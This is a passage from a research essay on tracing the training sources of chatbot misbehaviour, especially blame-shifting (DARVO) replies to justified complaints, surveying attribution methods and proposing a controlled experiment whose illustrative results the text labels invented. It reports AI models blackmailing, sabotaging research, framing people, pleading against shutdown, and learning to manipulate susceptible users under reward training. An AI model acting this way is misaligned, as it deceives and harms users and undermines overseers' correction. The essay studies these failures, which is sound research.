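The results of training on the stories show that changing how a base model predicts AI characters will behave can change how the finished model acts, but not that science fiction caused the original behaviour. A model that had learned blackmail from rewards might also have behaved better after training on millions of tokens about honest AIs.

Changes to post-training also worked very well. The table shows the results of training Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of example conversations. The rates are averages over three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

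| Extra example conversations | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| The AI resists a temptation much like those in the tests | About 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but with more explanation of its ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

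A successful remedy is not enough to identify the cause, since the stories would suggest pretraining and these conversations would suggest post-training. The researchers' explanation fits both results, because it blames a gap in post-training and the habits from pretraining that filled it. The evidence for the gap is stronger. For example, when the researchers added tool descriptions to some of the safety-training chats, misbehaviour fell faster, even though the tools were of no use in those chats. The evidence about what filled the gap is indirect, because nobody traced the blackmail to any documents. Changing the original pretraining text, as Tice and colleagues did, is a more direct test.

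The story experiment also lacked a useful comparison, because the model without stories skipped that training stage entirely. Some of the difference could therefore come from the extra training rather than the stories' content. Training a model on the same amount of unrelated fiction would have settled this. Some kinds of constitution document did work better than others, which suggests that content or style had at least some effect.

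Anthropic was studying its own model, so the researchers had access to the base model and training environments. Nobody could run or repeat these experiments without that access. The researchers also had a reason to prefer one explanation, since old stories on the web are a less embarrassing cause than badly designed rewards. In their favour, they do blame gaps in Anthropic's own safety training, and they admit that they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

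The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on the test. Haiku 4.5's own score is less impressive because, as Kutasov and colleagues disclose, Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike those in its training. Training a chatbot on sample complaints could likewise stop it from using DARVO on a benchmark, even if it still did so in real disputes.

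Outsiders can, however, use the name test by making the same justified complaint to a chatbot under its own name and under several others. If the chatbot used DARVO less often under its own name, post-training would probably be suppressing the tactic.

### Comparing checkpoints

When developers of open models publish checkpoints from throughout training, researchers can give each checkpoint the same test and see when a behaviour appears or fades. A rise in the behaviour between two checkpoints suggests that the training between them caused it, but doesn't show which documents or rewards were responsible.

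Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, compared 17 pretraining checkpoints of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, along with versions from three stages of post-training. They used persona vectors, a method that Runjin Chen and co-authors introduced in 2025 in research from Anthropic. A persona vector represents a trait as a direction in a model's internal activity. To find the one for "evil", the researchers had the model continue texts about a character called Alex who means to cause harm, and texts about a harmless Alex. A second model discarded continuations that were incoherent or failed to show the intended character. The vector is the difference between the average internal activity in the two sets:

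$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{evil}} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{evil}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Adding this vector to the model's activations while it writes should make the text more evil, and the size of the change measures how well the vector works.

The first working vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The true starting point may be earlier, but the method could not be applied to earlier checkpoints because the model either wrote incoherently or could not express the trait. Vectors from early checkpoints also worked on the finished chatbot, so post-training had evidently not replaced the model's original representation of these traits. Results for a second model, Apertus-8B, were broadly similar, but its vectors for evil from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished chatbot.

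During post-training, fine-tuning on example conversations weakened only the vector for impoliteness. The vectors for evil and sycophancy weakened at the next stage, DPO, and the final stage, reward training, changed little. If DARVO followed this pattern, a model might stop openly insulting people at one stage but keep shifting the blame until a later one. A study could detect this by scoring each move separately at every stage.

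These figures describe what happens when researchers push a model towards a trait, not how often it shows the trait unprompted. Comparing a base model with a chatbot also requires different prompts, which can distort the result. Moskvoretskii and colleagues think the vector for evil seemed to grow stronger after training on example conversations because the method works better on models that follow instructions. The effect also varied with the type of text. One vector raised the evil score, on a scale from 0 to 100, by 6.7 points when the model told a story and by 21.5 points when it wrote dialogue.

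The researchers also sorted the evil continuations into four kinds. The closest to DARVO is "threatened egotism", which means attacking people after being challenged. It was rare throughout pretraining, partly because of the situations in the prompts. A vector for evil in general is therefore a poor substitute for one built from DARVO itself. Building that vector would require replies to justified complaints, some using the tactic and others admitting the fault. Finding it in a base model would prove that the model can represent the tactic, but not that the finished chatbot's replies depend on it. Researchers could test that by suppressing the vector in the chatbot and checking whether DARVO became rarer.

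### Matching the wording

If a behaviour appears during pretraining, trillions of tokens could be responsible. The simplest way to search them is to look for the chatbot's own words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this for open OLMo models, whose full training data is available. One model's data comprised 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens from every stage of training. The system takes about 4.5 seconds to find the longest passages in a reply that occur word for word in the data, keep the longest or most unusual ones, and retrieve up to ten documents for each.

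In one demonstration, a model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the system matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to hobbit fan fiction. The model may well have learned the phrase from such stories, but the system only shows that the output and the retrieved document share some words. Liu and colleagues therefore warn users not to treat a retrieved document as the cause of the output.

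Shared wording is particularly weak evidence for a shared tactic. Lines such as "I never said that" and "you're twisting my words" also appear outside forum threads. The system selects for unusual passages, so it might leave out these lines because they consist of common words. Each match must also fall within a single sentence, whereas DARVO depends on how several sentences respond to a complaint. An apology from the same chatbot might match just as many forum threads, so researchers would need to trace a polite reply to the same complaint and compare the two before drawing conclusions from the matches for a DARVO reply.

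The opposite error is also possible, because a model can reuse an idea in different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming the variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it was much worse than a rival method at finding the true source, because each new name interrupted the match. Similarly, if a chatbot learned counter-accusation from forum threads but phrased it in its own polite style, its output would have few matches with those threads. A long, distinctive match would be good evidence that the model had memorised a passage, but the model could still have learned the tactic elsewhere.

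### Estimating a document's influence

Influence functions are meant to measure a document's effect on a reply, not its resemblance to it. The direct way to measure the effect would be to remove the document, retrain the model and see how much less probable the reply becomes. Since nobody can do this for billions of documents, researchers estimate the answer from the finished model. During training, each document nudges the model's parameters in a certain direction. If a nudge in that direction also makes the reply more probable, the document gets a high score:

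$$I(z, z') = \nabla_\theta L(z')^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

Here $z$ is the document, $z'$ is the reply, and $L$ is the model's loss on a text. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ measures how the loss changes as the parameters $\theta$ change, and $H^{-1}$ corrects for the loss being more sensitive to some parameter changes than to others. For a large model, researchers can only approximate $H$.

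*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied influence functions to a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down because it enjoys living and learning. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages only shared words with the reply. One, about Anglican bishops in colonial America, contained the word "existing". In a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passage came from a science-fiction story in which the computer Hal pleads with a human crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert.

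This is the nearest thing to direct evidence for the kind of source that Kutasov and colleagues inferred for blackmail. It also suggests that fiction about AI is only one of the sources, because the man in the desert is human. If a model can learn from stories about people to plead for its life, it could presumably learn from people's quarrels to claim injury. But Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the pretraining text, and they studied pretrained models, although a fine-tuned assistant had written the reply. They also found that influence was spread over many passages, so the top few explain only a small part of a typical reply.

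In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked whether high scores go to the right documents. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the cases that only the first models had learned, because they had good reason to think the removed sentences were responsible for those. With the best method for each pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the pattern in the easiest case, but only 30% in the hardest, which involved words like "himself". For facts, the figure was at most 35%.

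Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still related to the target. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. A search for the sources of a DARVO reply could similarly return threads with an insult but no denial, or complaints from people who really had been treated unfairly. Such threads might help a model learn parts of the tactic, but finding them wouldn't show that the model had learned the whole sequence from them.

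Sindlinger and colleagues ranked the sentences by comparing a correct example with an incorrect one that differed only in the target property. This comparison was essential for two of the four grammatical patterns. The equivalent for DARVO would be to score each document's influence on the DARVO reply, then subtract its influence on a civil admission of the same fault. Without the subtraction, pages about calendars might score highest when the dispute is about a date.

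Another way to look beyond subject matter is to measure how training examples influence a trait instead of a particular reply. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) does this by replacing the reply in the formula with an internal direction, such as the one for evil. The researchers tested the method on a model that had been fine-tuned on a mixture of normal and harmful opinions and had advised a user to take revenge with a gun or similar weapon bought on the black market. The standard method pointed to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while the new one pointed to examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. When the researchers removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained the model, its evil score fell substantially.

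Retraining makes this much better evidence of a cause than a ranking alone. However, the experiments used small fine-tuning sets, and scoring 1,000 examples took about 20 minutes. At that speed, scoring all 4,367 million documents in Dolma one after another would take around 160 years. A simpler version took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, so scoring Dolma would take about eight years. Using many machines at once could shorten this, but researchers would probably have to select likely documents first and might miss important ones.

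Checking the results also takes a lot of computation. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which also studied grammar, validation by retraining took about 5,700 hours of processor time. Without such a check, a high score may be poor evidence of a document's influence. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed examples or gave them more weight. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) adds that people could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A developer might prefer a method that attributes a chatbot's behaviour to web forums, while a critic might prefer one that attributes it to the developer's own examples.

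### Persona features and the pages that activate them

Researchers can use persona features to link a model's internal activity to kinds of document. They find these features with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activity into many thousands of features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. In 2025, Miles Wang and co-authors at OpenAI used one to look for the cause of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They found a "toxic persona" feature and showed that turning it up or down controlled the misalignment.

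In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for similar features in four open models and then for web pages that activate them. They first fine-tuned the models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Compared with training on good advice, this strengthened features for manipulation, sarcasm and attempts to bypass safety rules, and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity.

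Changing a single feature could have a large effect. In Gemma 3 27B, turning up a feature for a harmful persona led to misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. In Gemma 2 9B, turning down another feature cut the rate of misaligned answers in misaligned models to about 1%. Features picked at random almost never produced coherent misalignment. This is good evidence that some of these features control the behaviour, though only about a fifth of the candidates tested could produce misalignment.

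Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the features. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of people controlling others, and vigilante reports that presented harm as self-defence. Many came from blogs and opinion posts on political or moral subjects. The features for sarcasm responded to mockery and cynical criticism on many subjects. The method therefore appears able to find texts that share a manner but differ in wording and topic, as a search for DARVO must. The vigilante reports resemble the role reversal in DARVO, but the researchers did not look for denials or for replies to complaints.

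A match of this kind shows that a document contains something the feature responds to, but not that the model learned the feature from that document. Vetter and colleagues did not have the models' pretraining data and used a similar open collection instead, so they don't know whether any of the models trained on the top documents.

The researchers tested whether the documents could produce misalignment. When they cleaned up the human-written text and used it as the assistant's replies in fine-tuning, at most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and the model with that rate gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, the rate reached 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. Questions and answers based on randomly chosen documents produced a rate of 4.0% in the same model. The rate therefore depended both on the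 content of the top documents and on whether it was rewritten as something an assistant might say.

Vetter and colleagues suggest that the synthetic answers may link the assistant to a persona that the model had already formed in pretraining. This is similar to Minder and colleagues' finding that inserted comments influenced the finished model's choices only when the later example conversations resembled them. So if researchers fine-tuned a chatbot on the forum quarrels that best matched its DARVO replies and nothing changed, it could still have learned the tactic from those threads, because a few hundred web pages used as an assistant's answers are very different from the same pages scattered through pretraining.

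## A test to separate learned discourse from deliberate training

Tracing methods start with a finished chatbot, so they cannot show how it would have behaved after different training. A research group could find out by training several versions of the same model and changing only the suspected causes. The protocol below proposes such an experiment. Nobody appears to have run it, and all the results given for it are invented.

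### Two versions of the text and two kinds of reward

The experiment varies the forum threads in the pretraining text and the reward in post-training. It uses a two-by-two factorial design, which combines each version of the text with each kind of reward to give four groups of models.

To vary the text, the researchers first find quarrelsome threads, in which someone complains and the accused person responds with denials, attacks or claims of injury. One version of the corpus keeps these threads. The other replaces each with a civil thread of similar length on the same topic, in which someone also complains but the accused person admits the fault or explains calmly. Both versions keep threads whole.

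If researchers simply replaced the quarrels with random documents, the models would also differ in how much they had read about politics, relationships and other things people quarrel about. The two corpora should also match in how much text they repeat. In the filtered corpus that Tice and colleagues used, only about 454 billion of the 500 billion pretraining tokens were unique. If civil threads are scarce and some have to appear twice, the other corpus should repeat quarrelsome threads equally often. If quarrels prove too rare to have a measurable effect, the researchers could add threads to both versions, so that quarrels make up 1% of one and extra civil threads make up 1% of the other.

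In post-training, all the models first learn from the same example conversations. They then get equal amounts of reward training, in which a simulated user accuses the model of a mistake. In the neutral version, the model earns a reward for something unrelated to the dispute, such as following a requested format. In the other version, it earns a reward when the user withdraws the complaint by saying that the model was not at fault. Thanking the model for correcting a mistake does not count. The model is at fault in half of these conversations, and in the other half it can earn the reward honestly by showing that it was right. Neither version mentions DARVO or gives an example of it.

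Suppose the finished models use the full DARVO sequence in these shares of their replies to justified complaints:

| Pretraining text | Neutral reward | Reward for withdrawn complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Quarrels kept | 8% | 20% |
| Quarrels replaced by civil threads | 4% | 16% |

Keeping the quarrels adds 4 percentage points with either reward (8 − 4 and 20 − 16). Rewarding withdrawn complaints adds 12 points whether or not the quarrels are kept (20 − 8 and 16 − 4), three times the effect. The 4% in models with neither cause would have to come from somewhere else, such as quarrels in novels and court reports.

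These results contain no interaction, which means that the effect of the text doesn't depend on the reward:

$$(20 - 16) - (8 - 4) = 0.$$

If the models trained with both the quarrels and the reward had scored 30%, the quarrels would have added 14 percentage points with the reward and only 4 without it, an interaction of 10 points. That would suggest that the reward amplifies a tactic the models learned from the quarrels. If those models had scored 16%, the quarrels would have made no difference with the reward, which could then produce the tactic equally well from their other training text.

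Whether there is an interaction also depends on whether the researchers measure effects in percentage points or ratios. In the table, quarrels add four points under both rewards, so there is no interaction in points. But there is one in ratios, because quarrels double the rate under the neutral reward (from 4% to 8%) and raise it by only a quarter under the other one (from 16% to 20%). The researchers should choose the measure before they see any results.

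The 12-point effect would show what this kind of training does to these models, but not that any company trains its chatbot this way or would want the result. A business might reward its support chatbot for closing complaints, hoping it will solve customers' problems. If the chatbot instead learned to talk customers out of their complaints, that would be a reward side effect. The same reward could be deliberate training if the designers wanted customers to give up. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because they differ only in the designers' intent.

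### Twelve kinds of conversation

The test conversations vary in three ways, giving 12 combinations. The model is either at fault or falsely accused, the user is either polite or hostile, and the model speaks for itself, for a character or as an adviser.

The true-fault control matters most, because DARVO in Freyd's sense requires a real fault. In the exchange about the number of days from 3 March to 3 April, the researchers could insert an answer under the model's name, either 30, which is wrong, or 31, which is correct. The user then objects in the same words in both versions that the number is wrong. Only a model that stands by 30 is denying a real mistake. Inserting the answer means that every model faces the same accusation, but a model may treat an inserted mistake differently from its own, so a smaller set of conversations should use mistakes that the models made themselves.

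The comparison also shows which habit a model has learned. If keeping the quarrels raised the rate of attacks and claims of injury equally in both versions, the models would have learned to fight back against any accusation. If it raised the rate only when the model was wrong, they would seem to be covering up. But a model can cover up only a mistake it can recognise, so the researchers should ask each model the same question in a fresh conversation and separately analyse the cases where it answers correctly.

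Hostile users make the same complaint as polite users but add an accusation of bad faith, for example that the model knows the number is wrong and is trying to hide it. Any difference between the polite and hostile conversations therefore comes from the tone and the added accusation. This would test whether doubting a model's sincerity moves it further from the assistant persona than an ordinary correction does, an idea based on Lu and colleagues' findings.

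When the model speaks for a character, it might write the next line for a shop assistant who has given a customer the wrong change. As an adviser, it might help a user reply to a friend whose birthday the user forgot. In the versions where the accusation is false, the change was correct and the user did remember. If keeping the quarrels affected only the characters, the models would have learned the rhetoric without making it part of how the assistant behaves. If it affected only the advice, the chatbot would be using DARVO on behalf of its users, and sycophancy might contribute. The main result should come from conversations in which the model speaks for itself.

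### Scoring and registering the plan

Coders should see the complaint, the reply and the correct answer, but not which group the model belongs to. A different set of coders should score each of denial, attack and reversal. Coders may still recognise models from one group by their style. The researchers can check this by asking coders to guess each reply's group and seeing whether they do better than chance.

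The answer key should cover the consequences of each mistake as well as the mistake itself, because a chatbot that gets a date wrong by one day may be right that the mistake does no harm. On an older version of her page, Freyd notes that denying an act and denying its harm rest on different evidence, and that both denials may be justified even though making both can look suspicious.

There are so many replies that a language-model judge is almost unavoidable. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how to prepare one. In that study, 240 people predicted how a chatbot would judge various moral situations, and a language model scored the predictions. The researchers calibrated its scoring rules against three human raters and report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87. That is high, but the model had a fixed reference answer for each prediction.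 A judge of DARVO would have no reference reply, so it would need its own check.

Yakura and colleagues also publicly registered their plan in advance and left 80 pilot sessions out of the analysis. Both precautions would be useful here. They warn that the choice of prompts and responses can create the contrast that a study then reports as a finding. This could happen if researchers kept rewording the complaints until the four groups of models differed. Before training the first model, the researchers should publish the main outcome, the scale for measuring interactions, the number of training runs, and the rule for replies too incoherent to score. The main outcome could be the share of justified complaints to which the model, speaking for itself, responds with all three moves. The rates for single moves could be secondary outcomes.

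### How many conversations

Suppose the researchers have one model with a true rate of 4% and another with a true rate of 8%. They want an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), and they accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference in either direction when there is none. The standard formula for the number of conversations per model is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,\left[\,0.08 \times 0.92 + 0.04 \times 0.96\,\right]}{(0.08 - 0.04)^2} \approx 550.$$

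The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure how much the results vary by chance. Because the difference is squared, detecting one half as large would require roughly four times as many conversations.

An interaction is harder to detect because it combines four uncertain rates instead of two. Detecting an interaction of 4 points at rates near those in the table would take about 2,000 conversations per group. Within each group, the 550 or 2,000 conversations should each use a different complaint, because thousands of replies to one question about March would mostly show how the models respond to that question.

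### Why the training run is the unit

A group could easily hold 10,000 conversations with each of four models and measure those models' rates very precisely. It still could not tell whether the text caused the difference, because two models trained on the same text also differ. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between a trained model and the procedure that produced it. Tests on one model support conclusions about that model, but the claim that quarrels in training text cause DARVO is about the procedure, so testing it requires several models from each version.

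Nobody seems to have measured how much the rate of DARVO varies between repeated training runs, but researchers have measured this variation for accuracy on other tasks. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models three times on each of 25 corpora. For some corpora, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 percentage points of accuracy on most tasks. If the rate of DARVO varied as much, two models with identical training would differ by 4 points or more about 16% of the time. Variation between runs could then easily account for the whole effect attributed to the text in the invented results, however many conversations the researchers held.

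Other evidence suggests that pretraining is fairly stable. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes and found that average accuracy was largely consistent. Tice and colleagues cite this work to defend their use of single runs. But two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, and those models had only 410 million parameters, about a seventeenth as many as the models Tice and colleagues trained. Answers to individual questions also varied more than the averages did. Agreement between runs was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

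Later training can be less stable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning recipe, changing only random elements such as the order of the data, and found that the variance between runs was about twice the sampling variance. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models with two different rewards, three times each. For one of the rewards, the measured effects were 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, so a single run could have shown either a positive or a negative effect. The differences between runs were larger than those between the two rewards. The proposed experiment should therefore repeat its reward training as well as its pretraining.

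If the standard deviation between runs were 2 points, the researchers would need about six pretraining runs for each version of the text, with 550 conversations per model, to have an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point effect. Each pretrained model can go through both kinds of reward training, so 12 pretraining runs would produce 24 chatbots. The researchers could then measure the effect of the reward more easily by comparing two chatbots that share the same pretraining. At the price Tice and colleagues paid, the 12 runs would cost about $420,000.

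Too few runs can make a convincing result impossible. With three models per version, there are only 20 ways to divide the six models into two equal groups. A permutation test counts how many of these divisions would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Even if every model trained on quarrels scored higher than every other model, the two-sided p-value would be 2/20, or 0.1, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. With six models per version, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.002.

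*Shallow Beliefs* (2026), which studies whether training on synthetic documents protects models from a side effect of reward training, reports such a test. Its main error bars pool evaluation scores from all the runs in a condition. The paper acknowledges that this can understate the variation between runs, so it repeats the comparisons with one score per run. With four or five runs per condition, the lowest possible p-value was 0.008, which two comparisons reached.

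Sellam and colleagues' method accounts for chance in both the runs and the test items. It draws a random sample of the runs and a separate random sample of the items, allowing repeats in both, and recalculates the difference between conditions. Repeating this many times shows how much the difference might vary with other runs and other complaints.

### Cheaper versions with open models

Some of the necessary models already exist. Magnusson and colleagues trained models on several corpora, including a version of Dolma and the same corpus without its Reddit text. They have released the data and models for both, including three complete runs of each at one billion parameters. A research group would only have to put these six models through post-training and hold the conversations.

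The comparison is crude, because removing Reddit also removes friendly advice and leaves quarrels from other forums in place. Dolma's Reddit text may also contain few complete quarrels. Models this small may write replies too confused to score. With three runs per version, a permutation test could not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The models would be more useful for a pilot study of how much the rate of DARVO varies between runs, since the size of the full experiment depends on that variation.

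A group could also add the threads at the end of pretraining. In the shortest version of their experiment, Tice and colleagues trained a base model on another billion tokens, half from synthetic documents and half repeated from mid-training. The same method would work with quarrelsome or civil threads in place of the synthetic documents. If cost is proportional to the number of tokens, each run would take about 36 hours of processor time and cost around $65. Post-training would cost more, because the example conversations Tice and colleagues used alone came to about 4 billion tokens.

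At that price, a group could afford dozens of repeats. But they would all start from the same base model, so they would measure variation from only the last stage of pretraining. The threads would also come late in training and make up half of the added text, so a positive result would show only that such threads can teach the tactic. If even this concentrated exposure had no effect, the full experiment would look less promising.

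Researchers doing a full run would not have to build a corpus from scratch. *OLMo* (2024), which describes an open model trained on Dolma, notes that the tools for filtering, deduplicating and mixing that corpus are public. Researchers could use these tools on both versions of the text and change only the threads.

### A model trained on text from before the internet

If models learn DARVO from online discourse in particular, a model that has never read any should use it less. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present such a model in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture on web text. According to the models' download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the twin used the same amount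 of computation and is intended for controlled comparisons.

Researchers could give both base models the start of a dispute and compare how they continue it. The disputes should make sense to a reader in 1930, such as an argument over a bill that a clerk has added up wrongly. They should also be short, because Yakura and colleagues expected talkie to lose track of long conversations more easily than current models do.

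The two models differ in much more than whether they have read the internet:

- **Leaks.** Some later text got past the date filter. Talkie knows some details about the Second World War and the United Nations.
- **Scanning errors.** Software transcribed the old pages, often badly. In the developers' tests, models trained on such transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, or about 70% after simple cleaning.
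- **Subject and genre.** Patents and case law are not forum threads, and the web text also covers a century of events that the old text cannot.
- **Ability.** Talkie does worse than its twin on standard tests, even without the questions that nobody could have answered in 1930.

Comparing finished chatbots would add another problem. Talkie's example conversations came partly from etiquette and letter-writing manuals, which presumably recommend courtesy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged its replies during reward training, and a final round used conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. Models trained on web text therefore helped shape a chatbot meant to be free of the web's influence. Levine and colleagues acknowledge this, and mention that an earlier version answered in lists after reward training.

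*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of this. Its model, TypewriterLM, learned to answer from example replies made almost entirely of words from pre-1913 documents. But 15 of the training dialogues in one set take the assistant's lines directly from British parliamentary debates, where speakers often have to answer accusations. The pretraining text also includes 193 million tokens of parliamentary debate and 39 million tokens of proceedings from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Together these make up less than half a percent of the corpus, but they must include many people denying things they had done.

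People denied faults and blamed their accusers long before the internet, so a model trained on old text can also learn DARVO by imitation. If talkie and its twin used the tactic equally often, a model would not need online discourse to learn it, but pretraining text could still be the source. If only the twin used it, the web might be responsible, or the difference might come from scanning errors, genre or ability. Yakura and colleagues observe that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff date, and they compared talkie with GPT-5.5, which resembles talkie much less than the twin does.

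It would help to train a third model on recent books, newspapers and court decisions, with no forum text and with artificial scanning errors added. Comparing it with talkie would show the effect of the period, and comparing it with a model trained on the same recent text plus forum threads would show the effect of the forums.

### What outsiders can learn about closed models

Outsiders can test a commercial chatbot with the same 12 kinds of conversation, even though they cannot change its pretraining text or rewards. This would show how often it uses DARVO and under which conditions. The overall rate would be weak evidence of the cause. A rate of 8% would match the models pretrained with quarrels and given a neutral reward, but many other training histories could produce the same rate.

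The pattern across conversations could be more informative. A model that imitates quarrels should use the tactic mostly with hostile users, as people do. A model rewarded when users withdraw complaints might use it mostly with users who seem unsure of themselves, because they are the ones it can persuade. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, reward training taught a model to single out susceptible users. Researchers could first check whether the two patterns appear in the four groups of models, whose training they know. If the patterns do appear, finding one of them in a commercial chatbot would be a clue to how its developer trained it.

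Changes between versions are another clue. If only the newer of two releases used DARVO, and the developer had disclosed that they shared a base model, then something after pretraining must have changed, possibly the rewards, the example conversations or the hidden instructions. Testers can sometimes avoid the consumer app's hidden instructions by using the developer's API, which helps rule those out as the cause.

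More direct evidence would require the developer's cooperation. Carroll and colleagues point out that researchers have trouble studying deployed recommendation systems without the owners' permission, which owners rarely give because the findings could damage their reputation. Chatbot developers have a similar reason to refuse.

### Documents that would show intent

A chatbot's behaviour cannot show what its designers wanted, so evidence of deliberate training has to come from records of their decisions. Carroll and colleagues describe a definition of intent for AI systems that Ashton modelled on criminal law. Under this definition, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. These conditions apply at least as well to a company, so investigators could look for documents showing what alternatives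 the company considered, what it measured, what it expected and what it hoped to gain.

| Document | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Instructions telling graders to prefer replies that blame the user | The company trained for the tactic |
| A request for example conversations in which the assistant uses the tactic | The same, if the examples went into the released model |
| A reward that counts withdrawn complaints as successes | The company wanted fewer complaints, and the tactic may be a side effect |
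| Test results showing a rise in the tactic, dated before a decision to release the model | The company knew about the side effect and accepted it |
| A published policy against manipulating users | The company's stated aim, which its actual rewards may contradict |

Researchers would need to check when documents were written, because a memo that praises the tactic after release doesn't show that anyone planned it. They would also need records linking the examples or grading instructions to the released model, because a file of manipulative dialogues might belong to a safety team's test of detection methods.

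Knowingly keeping a side effect of training falls between accident and design. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosophical view that a manipulator need only intend to reach some goal and be reckless about the means. On that view, a company would be manipulating customers if it rewarded its chatbot when they withdrew complaints, saw the chatbot start blaming them, and released it anyway, even if no document mentioned wanting DARVO. "Deliberate training" would still be too strong if it means that the designers intended the behaviour itself.
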